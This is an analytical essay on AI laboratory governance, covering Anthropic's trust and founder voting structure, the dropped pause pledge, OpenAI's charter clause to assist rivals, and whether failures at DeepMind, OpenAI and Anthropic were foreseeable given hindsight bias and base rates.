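The trust's earlier position was formally stronger because it elected four directors outright, but it did not keep those seats filled. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and the chief executive could break most ties.

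How anyone could dissolve the trust is less clear. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as it stood before the sale, that let shareholders override the trust. Converting its share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shares. The power to dissolve it therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, so loops could only presume that some large majority of shareholders would be enough.

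thezvi concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Staff who have given stock away probably care more than most about Anthropic's mission, though a higher share price still means more money for the charities they chose. If thezvi is right, the trust is safe from the founders acting alone and from outside investors, but not from an alliance of executives and staff. A similar alliance reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023.

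The founders' majority isn't permanent. A founder who leaves, dies or sells too many shares can lose membership of Founder LLC, and the LLC's special vote begins to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. The trust would then have the most influence on the board. Directors' staggered three-year terms would also slow a hostile takeover. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the public-benefit rules.

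### Which conflicts the safeguards would stop

The table applies each safeguard to some conflicts that could plausibly arise.

| Safeguard | Would probably stop | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Public benefit corporation** | Shareholders forcing directors to put profit above everything else | Directors who sincerely decide that profit and the public benefit point the same way |
| **Long-Term Benefit Trust** | Shareholders filling the whole board with people who care only about returns | A quick release that the founders want, or any decision on which founders and staff unite against the trust |
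| **Founder LLC** | A hostile takeover, or a revolt by outside investors who want faster growth | A decision by four founders to relax the safeguards |
| **Approval rule in version 3.0** | The chief executive citing careless rivals as a major reason to go ahead, without asking the board and the trust | The same decision when the board and the trust accept the argument |

None of these safeguards limits the power of suppliers. Google and Amazon cannot outvote anyone, but Anthropic runs on their computers and has promised to pay each of them more than $100 billion. Microsoft, similarly, supplied OpenAI's computing in 2023 but had no seat on its board.

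Most of Anthropic's governance structure deals with outsiders who want the company to be less careful than its leaders do. It would help less if the leaders themselves became convinced that caution was a mistake, which is how Anthropic came to drop its pause pledge. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without a dispute with investors. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board when version 3.0 took effect, but they might well have agreed with Anthropic's reasons.

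Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the press that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Defenders can reply that no company has a body able to overrule its founders, staff and shareholders together, and that Anthropic's trustees have more power over its board than outsiders have at most rivals. That comparison is fair, but the founding argument depended on Anthropic keeping its commitments under this kind of pressure.

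### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, wrote most of it, according to TIME. OpenAI feared that the last stages of building AGI would become a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

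In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a promise to help the winner lowers enmity. If competitors believe the promise, both they and the company that made it have less reason to hurry.

OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the clause, but very little now supports it. None of the main terms that the attorneys general obtained in 2025 requires OpenAI to help a competitor. OpenAI's leaders would themselves decide whether the clause applied, and for it to apply they would have to answer three questions against their own interest.

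OpenAI's leaders would first have to agree that the other project shared their values and took safety seriously. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but they compete with former colleagues there for customers and staff, so they are unlikely to judge it generously.

OpenAI's leaders would also have to admit that the other project was clearly closer. A company that is behind on a test can believe that its next model will put it back in front, and it would often be right. If a rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI's leaders might put their own chance at 55%, and a gap that small would hardly persuade them to close down.

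Finally, OpenAI's leaders would have to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People disagree about how to measure that, so leaders who did not want to stop competing could argue that the rival was further from success.

Even leaders who answered all three questions honestly would have to persuade the company's investors and employees. Competition authorities would also want to examine an agreement by one leading company to stop competing with another. The clause was easiest to keep in 2018, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit that would have given up comparatively little by joining another laboratory, and when no project was close to triggering it.

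Staff could still cite the clause in an argument about sharing safety research, and a future Foundation board could treat it as evidence of what the mission requires. But it is hard to imagine OpenAI fully applying the clause while the company has a realistic chance of winning.

The two companies' surviving promises fit together only if one laboratory is far ahead. Anthropic promises to slow down if it has a clear lead, and OpenAI promised to stop if it is clearly behind, so neither promise applies when both are close to the front.

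### What safety researchers expected from Anthropic

Many people outside Anthropic had made plans that relied on its commitments. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an April retrospective on LessWrong, describes the plan for making AI go well as its author had understood it in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments to pause when models became dangerous.
2. Build AI systems strong enough to do useful research but weak enough to control.
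3. Use their work to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies and governments might agree to pause once the danger was clear. Anthropic had a large part in this plan. Researchers invested heavily in the company as a place to do technical work, pioneer voluntary commitments and gain a "seat at the table". They also worked on testing models for dangerous abilities, because a conditional promise is useless if nobody can tell when the condition has been met.

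By the author's account, the community largely carried out the plan, but several parts of it failed. Policy efforts fell short, AI advanced quickly, and the community "went 'all-in' on Anthropic and lost its independence". A researcher who works at a company, or whose friends and funders have money in it, has reasons to go easy on it when it changes a promise. Open Philanthropy had at least planned a review of its OpenAI grant, while the research community planned no similar review as it moved towards one employer.

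A commenter objected that this plan, which they called the "Constellation Plan", had belonged to one group, and that others in the field had worked to keep different plans going. The correction is useful, since Yudkowsky and others had never relied on the scaling policy. But many of the people who did rely on it could have pushed for outside rules instead, and the time they hoped to gain depended largely on a promise that Anthropic's board could change.

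The author does not think the field has already lost, partly because techniques for making current models behave well have worked better than expected, and partly because Anthropic now seems more likely to gain a lead and keep it. In 2024 the author's group regarded winning the race by many months as a distant second choice. Under version 3.0, a clear lead is one of the few circumstances in which Anthropic still promises to wait.

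## Which failures could have been foreseen

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and several people then said they had never expected the company to keep it. Some of them probably hadn't, but that is easy to say afterwards. Whether the founders and funders of AI laboratories made mistakes depends on what they could have known when they decided.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

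Knowing how something turned out makes that outcome seem to have been more likely all along. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reported three experiments on this effect with Israeli students. In the main one, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence saying that one of those outcomes had happened, whether or not it had.

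Students who had read no result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning and the Gurkas 21.3%. Those who read that the British had won gave the British 57.2%, and those who read, falsely, that the Gurkas had won gave the Gurkas 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students who had read a result rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

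He then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the result had answered, and those who knew a result guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Imagining now how the future looked to OpenAI's founders in 2015 is much the same task.

Students' beliefs about who won also changed which facts seemed important to them. The account of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Readers of OpenAI's early emails face a similar problem. Altman's remark that AI was going to happen anyway stands out because a race followed, while remarks that suggested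 other outcomes get little attention.

Learning of a result about doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it, so a rough correction for hindsight is to halve the odds. If someone now thinks there was a 60% chance in 2014 that DeepMind's ethics board would lapse, halving the odds from 60:40 to 30:40 gives about 43%. That is still high enough that the board's survival was worth examining before the sale.

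The correction shouldn't be taken too literally. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the 1975 study, with 890 participants, and two less prominent attempts that failed. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real. But its size will vary, and warning people about it does little to remove it.

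A related error affects how people judge the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk was 8% in both cases. Over all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

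In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. Even participants who said that results should not count rated the successful decisions higher. So the failure of DeepMind's ethics board and the survival of OpenAI do not alone show that Hassabis was wrong to sell or that OpenAI's founders planned well.

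Baron and Hershey make one exception, for cases where the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because the result can then be a clue to it. Nobody outside the two companies has seen the terms of DeepMind's sale, but Google let the board lapse easily, which is some evidence that the terms were weak.

### A test with three parts

A fair test has to look at each decision on the day somebody made it. It asks about three things:

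- **Evidence.** Could the decision-makers have known the relevant fact, or how often similar plans fail?
- **Warning.** Did anyone point out the danger publicly before the decision, or did the decision-makers' own documents name it?
- **Alternative.** Could they have chosen something else that would have left them better off if the premise failed?

A failure was foreseeable if good evidence, a warning and an alternative all existed at the time. It was partly foreseeable if there was evidence but the warning or the alternative was missing or weak. If there was no good evidence, the failure is visible only in hindsight.

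The nurse who bought a flat beside her hospital should have seen the risk that her ward would move if the hospital had already moved two wards in five years, a colleague had told her that hers might be next, and she could have rented for a year. She was unlucky if the hospital announced its first ever ward move a month after she signed.

A warning written before a project failed is evidence that the failure could have been foreseen, because its author did not yet know the result. But a warning alone proves little, since someone objects to almost every large project. A lack of warnings doesn't prove that nobody foresaw the failure, because people may have kept quiet.

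### What critics wrote from 2015 to 2017

Scott Alexander published his essay on OpenAI on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch. He imagined thinkers in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a version that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household, even though a small mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. He thought OpenAI was also trying to prevent a monopoly at the risk of a catastrophic accident. He argued that a careful team that discovers how to build powerful AI will spend time testing it, but if the team has published its work, "the most careless person in the world" can skip the tests and build it first.

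He stated his assumptions openly. He thought AI might leap from animal to superhuman ability within weeks, and that such a system would be hard to control. He agreed that OpenAI's model would make the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable. He ended by hoping that Musk, Altman and Thiel knew something he did not.

The founders read Alexander's essay within weeks. Someone sent Musk a link to it, and Sutskever responded to it in the email telling Musk that OpenAI would later share less of its science. Sutskever accepted the point about a sudden leap and proposed that OpenAI become less open before one happened. This would have met Alexander's objection to openness, but it did not address the competition he had described. People in the field had told Alexander that competition was already "heating up", with teams moving faster than anyone had expected, and he saw OpenAI as an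 act of desperation by people who could not otherwise keep up.

Alexander's second point has held up better than his main one. AI has not leapt from animal to superhuman ability in a month, and *What just happened?* credits Paul Christiano with arguing correctly in 2018 that progress would be more gradual. OpenAI also stopped publishing most of its methods. But competition could make laboratories hurry without a sudden leap, so Alexander was right about the race partly for reasons he did not emphasise.

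The blogger Ben Hoffman wrote two essays soon after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that if OpenAI and DeepMind were on the path to superintelligence, OpenAI had taken away the comfortable lead that would have let DeepMind stop and check its work. He added that OpenAI's published research would help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

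If the two laboratories were not on that path, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups working directly on controlling superintelligence. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined, and it would also take up a good deal of Karnofsky's time. Hoffman thought this second possibility was more likely than the one his best-remembered warning addressed.

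Many of the replies avoided his argument about DeepMind. One reader said that most machine-learning researchers saw people who worried about superintelligence as cranks. Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, said its models struggled with simple language tasks, and nobody there could imagine such systems suddenly becoming generally intelligent. Commenters then argued at length over whether people in the AI safety community had threatened researchers.

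These replies at least show how the future looked to informed people in 2017. If powerful AI was generations away, an extra laboratory hardly mattered. Hoffman also reported that many people he knew had tried to make a case for OpenAI, but he had found nobody who would defend its original plan as their own opinion. This suggests that people doubted the plan in private more than they criticized it in public.

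Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price of the seat was worrying. The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He expected that people deciding a year later where to work or give would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

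Readers answered that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it needed no endorsement. One pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion, and that $30 million might be a large share of OpenAI's actual cash. Hoffman replied that in that case the grant was helping to expand an organisation he thought increased the danger. That reader was right about the money, since the grant would have covered about a fifth of OpenAI's spending in 2018.

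Neither Hoffman nor his critics predicted how Open Philanthropy's influence would end. He worried about how other people would interpret the grant, and they argued about how much OpenAI needed it. They did not foresee that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI little more than two years later, about 33 times the size of the grant.

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, the OpenAI employee Jacob Hilton partly defended the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He stressed that the nonprofit's board was OpenAI's highest authority, that investors had signed papers putting the mission ahead of profit, and that the Charter showed awareness of racing. He estimated that about 100 researchers worked on making models more capable and 30 on alignment, and he thought the balance should shift. He accepted that releasing GPT-3 had made other companies more competitive about language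 models, and judged that this had been "challenging, but not impossible, to foresee".

A critic replied to Hilton that almost nobody held three of the five misconceptions he corrected, and that his post worked much like an advertisement for OpenAI's safety. In March 2026 Hilton added that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI, and warned readers that the company's leaders tended to make misleading statements. He still roughly endorsed his May 2024 retrospective on how accurate the claims had been when he made them, though his views had become somewhat more negative. His case is a reason to be careful with hindsight, because he worked inside the company, wrote in good faith, and was reassured by the same legal structure that later proved so weak.

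The table sets the objections against the decisions they could have influenced.

| Objection | Too late for | In time for |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues' race model (2013) | None of the four decisions | All of them |
| Alexander on openness (December 2015) | OpenAI's founding, by six days | The 2017 grant |
| Hoffman's two essays (2017) | OpenAI's founding and the grant | OpenAI's 2019 company, Anthropic's founding |
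| Adam Shimi's question whether OpenAI's work increased the risk (August 2020) | The release of GPT-3 | Anthropic's founding, the release of ChatGPT |

The list is short partly because people held back. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo writes that there were very few other public discussions of the question before ChatGPT, and blames an extreme fear of criticising powerful people. When he reread Shimi's post, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. When people are afraid to object, hearing few objections is weaker evidence that a plan is sound than founders think.

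### Base rates from outside AI

OpenAI's founders could have learned a lot about control from ordinary companies. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. Fewer than a quarter still held the job when their company went public, and most of those who left had not wanted to. He argued that founders need other people's money and skills, and have to give up control to get them.

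Musk knew from experience that a board can remove a chief executive, even a founder. In 2000 the board of the company that became PayPal replaced him as chief executive while he was abroad. His successor was Peter Thiel, who later became one of OpenAI's first donors. In 2007 Musk chaired Tesla's board when it removed Martin Eberhard, one of the founders, as chief executive.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google and Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook are exceptions. They kept control after selling shares to the public because they held stock with extra votes. All of this was public before 2015, and it suggests that founders tend to lose control unless they have written it into the company's ownership structure.

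For the sale of organisations with a mission, there are well-known cases but no good count. Four that people could have looked up in 2014 are:

- **The Times (1981).** Rupert Murdoch gave the British government undertakings to respect the newspaper's editorial independence, with independent directors to protect it. He forced out its editor, Harold Evans, about a year later.
- **Ben & Jerry's (2000).** Unilever agreed to an independent board with contractual authority over the ice-cream maker's social mission. In 2014 that board was still in place.
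- **The Wall Street Journal (2007).** Murdoch's News Corporation accepted a committee with a say over the dismissal of the top editor. He resigned within months, and the committee complained that the company had told it too late.
- **Cadbury (2010).** During its bid for the British chocolate maker, Kraft said it expected to keep a factory near Bristol open. It announced the closure a week after taking control.

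Three of the four assurances failed within about a year. The cases are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating a failure rate, because buyers who keep their word rarely make the news. Ben & Jerry's had the strongest contract, and its arrangement lasted longest. When its board fell out with Unilever in 2022 over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, the board could at least go to court. Even so, co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, saying the company had lost its independence.

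### The premises put to the test

Musk could have foreseen that he might not keep a leading say in OpenAI. His own career had given him evidence of this risk, Wasserman had published a general warning to founders, and Musk could have asked for a written agreement before giving tens of millions of dollars. Donors usually have fewer rights than chief executives, which makes the case for a contract stronger.

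The nonprofit board's loss of practical control was harder to foresee. In 2015 OpenAI had pledges of $1 billion, no investors and no staff with a share in its profits. The danger was much clearer by 2019, when OpenAI adopted profit caps and conflict-of-interest rules because its leaders expected money to create pressure. These measures protected the board's votes but did little about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers or on employees who could leave. OpenAI's leaders might have given the board its own advisers, or agreed with Microsoft in advance how the company would run if the board dismissed the chief executive. But the best-known critics of the time were writing about openness and racing, and there seems to have been no prominent warning about this weakness.

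DeepMind's founders could have foreseen that their influence would fade. The newspaper cases showed what can happen to a committee that the buyer doesn't want to consult, and the founders' demand for an ethics board shows they thought Google might misuse the technology. They had other bidders, and could have made a contract with an outside body a condition of sale. It is unknown whether Google would have agreed, but its answer would have shown them how far they could rely on its promise.

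Open Philanthropy's case is harder to judge. DeepMind's secrecy about its ethics board was public knowledge by January 2017, which was a recent warning from within AI about informal influence. In its own write-up, Open Philanthropy made the grant depend on the partnership and said it expected future disagreements with OpenAI. It also had an obvious alternative, which was to fund only safety research, as OpenAI had first asked. Yet a board seat was a real legal position, unlike anything DeepMind had, and few people in early 2017 knew that OpenAI would need billions. Open Philanthropy could have foreseen that a three-year grant would give it influence for about three years, but it could not easily have foreseen how suddenly other money would arrive.

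OpenAI's founders had better warning that competitors would respond. Armstrong and colleagues had published their race model two years earlier, though its assumptions were simple and a reasonable founder might have doubted that it described Google. But by the morning of the launch, Altman expected counteroffers from DeepMind. The founders could have tried to negotiate with DeepMind first, or started a smaller institute that did not compete for the same researchers. Musk told Levy that they had "debated quite a bit" whether a villain might use their technology. They seem to have given much less thought to rivals who meant no harm but were in a hurry.

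Anthropic's founders knew still more. Dario Amodei had largely written OpenAI's Charter, which warned of a race, and the founders took the problem seriously enough to hold Claude back in 2022. They foresaw the failure but judged that the benefits of having a careful company at the frontier were worth the risk.

The replacement premise is a difficult case because it was true of some work and false of other work. People who advanced language models between 2018 and 2020 had one good clue that others would not soon do the same, since so few others believed in it. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote a long document around 2018 arguing that large amounts of computing power would carry AI most of the way, but never released it. When Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, told colleagues there in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, almost nobody except Shane Legg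 was sympathetic.

Someone who sees what most experts have missed has an unusual opportunity, but can't also assume that those experts are about to do the same thing. Anyone who thought about it at the time could have seen this. Hoffman had argued publicly in 2017 that OpenAI was adding competition to the field, and researchers could have worked with smaller models or kept their results private for longer. They could not have known how much money a chatbot would attract, which determined whether a delay of a year or two mattered a little or a lot.

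The pledge premise failed in a way that Anthropic's founders had already seen at OpenAI, where they watched a laboratory with a strong founding mission change under pressure. They left partly because they distrusted its direction. Anthropic also acknowledged the danger in the escape clause of its 2023 policy. It could have given an outsider the power to enforce the pledge, or told the public plainly that its board could withdraw it. The people who relied on the pledge could also have foreseen the risk by reading the footnote.

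Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founding argument required it only to be more careful than the company that would have taken its place, not to keep every promise. That is a fair defence of the founding, but it does not help people who took a job there, or decided against campaigning for a law, because they thought the company's promises were binding.

### What few people could have known

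The cost of building leading models is the strongest candidate for a surprise. In December 2015, OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of $1 billion over the next few years. Within two years, its leaders thought they needed billions. Hassabis later said he had expected to need about $7 billion before he sold DeepMind. If so, at least one competitor had foreseen the problem.

His recollection may be accurate, but hindsight distorts this kind of memory. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three effects that can occur independently: people misremember their earlier judgements, feel that the result was bound to happen, and feel that they could have predicted it. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months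 later, they remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. A note Hassabis wrote in 2013 would be far better evidence than an interview he gave after training costs had risen.

OpenAI's founders can be excused for expecting donations to be enough in 2015, because they didn't foresee the cost. But the cost was no longer a surprise when they designed the for-profit company in 2019, so they don't have the same excuse for the weaknesses of that structure.

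It was hard to predict how quickly or slowly AI would progress. Alexander feared a leap within weeks, the start-up employee who answered Hoffman could not see a path from existing models to general intelligence, and Open Philanthropy thought transformative AI was possible within 20 years. Nobody could have used such forecasts to time a grant or a founding. But most of the premises could fail at any speed of progress. For example, a buyer can ignore an ethics board even when progress is slow, and two laboratories can compete for staff years before either has anything dangerous.

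Boards had lost fights with their staff over dismissing a leader before Altman's dismissal was reversed. In June 2012 the University of Virginia's board forced out its president, Teresa Sullivan, and reinstated her 16 days later after protests by staff and students. In 2014 the New England supermarket chain Market Basket dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees stopped supplying the shops and customers stayed away. He returned within about two months, after agreeing to buy the company.

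Those cases were rare, and in neither did a rich partner offer to hire the whole staff at once. That offer is why OpenAI's reversal took only days. The founders could hardly have imagined it in 2015, when there was no such partner. But the directors who acted in November 2023 knew that employees were about to sell shares and that Microsoft ran OpenAI's computers. They should have expected serious resistance, though perhaps not more than 700 signatures over a weekend.

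### Where the premises held

The four decisions and five premises are not a random sample. Suppose 50 founders each rely on a premise that holds 80% of the time. It will fail for about ten of them. If a historian writes only about those ten, the premise will appear to fail every time, and readers will wonder how anyone could have believed it. So it matters that each of the five premises also held somewhere:

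- **Control.** Anthropic's seven founders had a majority of the votes after its share sale in 2026, nearly six years after they started. At OpenAI, Altman, who is also a founder, still runs the company.
- **Influence.** Google kept its promise to supply DeepMind with money and computing power, and Hassabis led the laboratory for 12 years after selling it.
- **Rivals.** Google did not reorganise its AI work around OpenAI for seven years.
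- **Replacement.** By 2025 at least six companies could have built a leading model, so the absence of any one would have delayed the next by weeks.
- **Pledges.** Google kept its ban on weapons work for nearly seven years, from 2018 to 2025. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon penalised it.

Several of these successes have an explanation that would have helped in 2014 or 2015. Anthropic's founders wrote their control into the share structure, and Google had its own reasons to give DeepMind more computers. Most of the promises that failed were neither enforceable nor beneficial to the person who had to keep them. This pattern deserves some suspicion because it comes from few cases and was picked out by someone who already knew the results.

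The critics are a selected group too. People remember Alexander and Hoffman because competition did grow, and forget the critics of projects that went well. Some of Alexander's and Hoffman's claims also look weaker now, including Alexander's scenario of a sudden leap in AI capability and Hoffman's view that probably neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. Their essays count as warnings because they described a specific way the plan could go wrong, whether or not the two were reliable forecasters in general.

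There is less selection bias in the choice of decisions than in the choice of premises. The sale of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic involve three of the leading laboratories, so any history of the field would include them however they had turned out. The missing cases are people who considered starting a laboratory and decided against it. If some of them were right, there is no record of it.

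The table gives a verdict on each decision as of the date it was made. The verdict on the 2017 grant is the most open to dispute.

| Premise and decision | Evidence at the time | Warning beforehand | Another course | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control:** Musk's gifts to OpenAI, from 2015 | Strong: founders often lost control, as he had at PayPal | General: Wasserman's work on founders | A written agreement with conditions | Foreseeable |
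| **Control:** the nonprofit board's hold on the company, 2015 | Weak: no investors, and $1 billion in pledges | None prominent | Unclear | Visible only in hindsight |
| **Control:** the same, 2019 | Good: staff had a share in profits and outside money was needed | Partial: OpenAI's own rules on conflicts of interest | Separate advisers, and terms agreed with Microsoft | Partly foreseeable |
| **Influence:** DeepMind's sale, 2014 | Good: similar assurances had failed at newspapers | General: the Wall Street Journal committee's complaint | Other bidders, or an outside body with a contract | Foreseeable |
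| **Influence:** Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | Mixed: a real seat, but payments for only three years | Partial: its own write-up expected disagreements | A grant for safety research alone | Partly foreseeable |
| **Rivals:** OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Good: companies were already bidding for the same staff | Yes: the 2013 race model | Talks with DeepMind, or a smaller institute | Foreseeable |
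| **Rivals:** Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Strong: OpenAI's effect on the field | Yes: OpenAI's Charter, largely by one of the founders | Safety research without a leading model | Foreseeable, and foreseen |
| **Replacement:** scaling up language models, 2018–2020 | Good on direction, since few others believed in it, and poor on size | Partial: Hoffman on added competition | Smaller models, or less publication | Partly foreseeable |
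| **Pledges:** Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Strong: its founders had seen OpenAI change | Yes: the policy's own exceptions | Outside enforcement, or a plainer description | Foreseeable |

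## Whether weighing several perspectives would have done better

People could have at least partly foreseen most of these failures, so a better way of deciding might have prevented some of them. The obvious candidate is cluster thinking, which limits how much any one uncertain argument can count. How much it would have helped depends on how much damage a missing premise does and on whether premises fail separately or together.

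### What one missing premise costs

Suppose a bet is worth +10 if it succeeds and −10 if any of its premises fails. The person making it has written down three independent premises and thinks each is 80% likely. All three hold 80% × 80% × 80% = 51.2% of the time, so the bet is worth 51.2% × 10 − 48.8% × 10, or about +0.2, which slightly favors making it.

Suppose the plan also depends on a fourth, unstated premise that is also 80% likely. The chance of success falls to 41%, and the bet is worth about −1.8. For the bet to break even on average, the unstated premise would have to be almost 98% likely, and few claims about how rivals or business partners will behave are that certain.

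If an argument is strong enough, a bet based on it can still be worth making when one premise has been left out. If the three stated premises are each 90% likely, the bet is worth +4.6 with no hidden premises, +1.7 with one hidden premise that is 80% likely, and −0.7 with two such premises.

The size of the loss matters as much as the odds. If a failed premise led to a loss of 1 instead of 10, the bet with four premises at 80% would be worth +3.5, and the omission would hardly matter. A failed premise does little damage if it leads a small research institute to close after three years, but much more if it underlies a laboratory that goes on to compete with Google.

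### When premises fail together

Those sums treat the premises as independent, but the need for capital connected several of them. It made OpenAI's nonprofit depend on Microsoft, left Open Philanthropy with little influence once richer backers arrived, and gave Anthropic a reason not to pause.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the work needs far more capital than anyone expected. Each premise has a 35% chance of holding if it does and a 95% chance if it doesn't, so each premise taken alone is still 80% likely.

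| How the premises relate | Chance that three hold | Value of the bet | Chance that four hold | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51% | +0.2 | 41% | −1.8 |
| Partly linked by the need for capital | 65% | +3.1 | 61% | +2.3 |
| All hold or fail together | 80% | +6.0 | 80% | +6.0 |
| The need for capital has become certain | 4% | −9.1 | 1.5% | −9.7 |

The shared cause improves the bet because failures are concentrated in the quarter of cases where capital runs short, and the premises mostly hold in the rest. The hidden fourth premise therefore lowers the bet's value by 0.8 instead of 2. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the five premises as if they were independent judges the founders too harshly.

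But this is reassuring for the founders only while the shortage is unlikely. By the autumn of 2017, OpenAI's leaders thought they needed billions of dollars, which puts them near the table's last row. Someone who had rated each premise 80% likely in 2015 should have lowered all the ratings at that point, instead of waiting for each premise to fail.

Backups protect an organisation less when the same cause can make them all fail. Suppose an organisation has three safeguards, each of which fails 20% of the time and any one of which would be enough. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. If the need for capital links them as above, all three fail 6.9% of the time, more than eight times as often. A belief that the company must keep up with its rivals could weaken three seemingly separate protections at Anthropic at once, namely its trust, its published pledges and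 its founders' votes. Similarly, three advisers who have read the same essays and work for the same few employers are little more useful than one.

### Evidence from forecasting

In a 2014 essay on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky argued that cluster thinking resembles the methods of successful forecasters. As evidence, he cited a passage by the election forecaster Nate Silver about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain events by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst when they made long-range predictions within their own speciality, and a founder with a theory about how AI will develop is in roughly that position.

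This is good evidence that people who consult several models predict better, though even the foxes did worse than simple statistical rules. It is weaker evidence about founding a laboratory, because Tetlock could score his experts on thousands of predictions and nobody founds enough AI laboratories to have a comparable record. OpenAI's founders also changed the race they were trying to predict, which people forecasting an election usually don't do.

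Starting in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues took part in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They found that moving the average of many people's forecasts further from 50% made it more accurate, because each person held only part of the relevant information. Karnofsky's version of cluster thinking includes "regression to normality", which requires stronger arguments for stranger conclusions. The tournament supports consulting many people, but it doesn't show that the combined answer should be cautious.

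AI is an awkward case for Tetlock's foxes, the forecasters who weigh several perspectives. Few people at DeepMind shared Dario Amodei's and Jan Leike's early faith in computing power. *What just happened?* notes that the two were right about the direction but expected AGI to have arrived by now. A fox at DeepMind who gave due weight to expert opinion would have made a worse prediction. Tetlock's hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, also had occasional bold successes, but many more false alarms.

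### Applying it to the four decisions

The table lists the ordinary perspectives available when people made each decision, to help show what cluster thinking would have recommended. The list is a rough judgement, and a determined advocate could lengthen either column.

| Decision | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind's sale (2014)** | A rich owner gives research stability, and investors were losing patience | Buyers often drop assurances that they gave to win a sale |
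| **OpenAI's founding (2015)** | Competition restrains monopolies, the team was excellent, and most experts thought powerful AI was far away | Charities seldom keep up with large companies, and founders often fall out over control |
| **Open Philanthropy's grant (2017)** | Directors hear more than outsiders do, and a large funder can afford some risky grants | Donors seldom steer an organisation that can find richer backers, and the funder's staff had personal ties to OpenAI |
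| **Anthropic's founding (2021)** | The founders had built leading models, and rivals were going ahead anyway | The founders had just watched another mission-driven laboratory change under pressure |

It isn't clear that cluster thinking would have stopped any of the four decisions. A sensible person who weighed everything in the table might have made all of them. The case for founding OpenAI was particularly strong, since the experts' doubts about powerful AI made the venture seem harmless.

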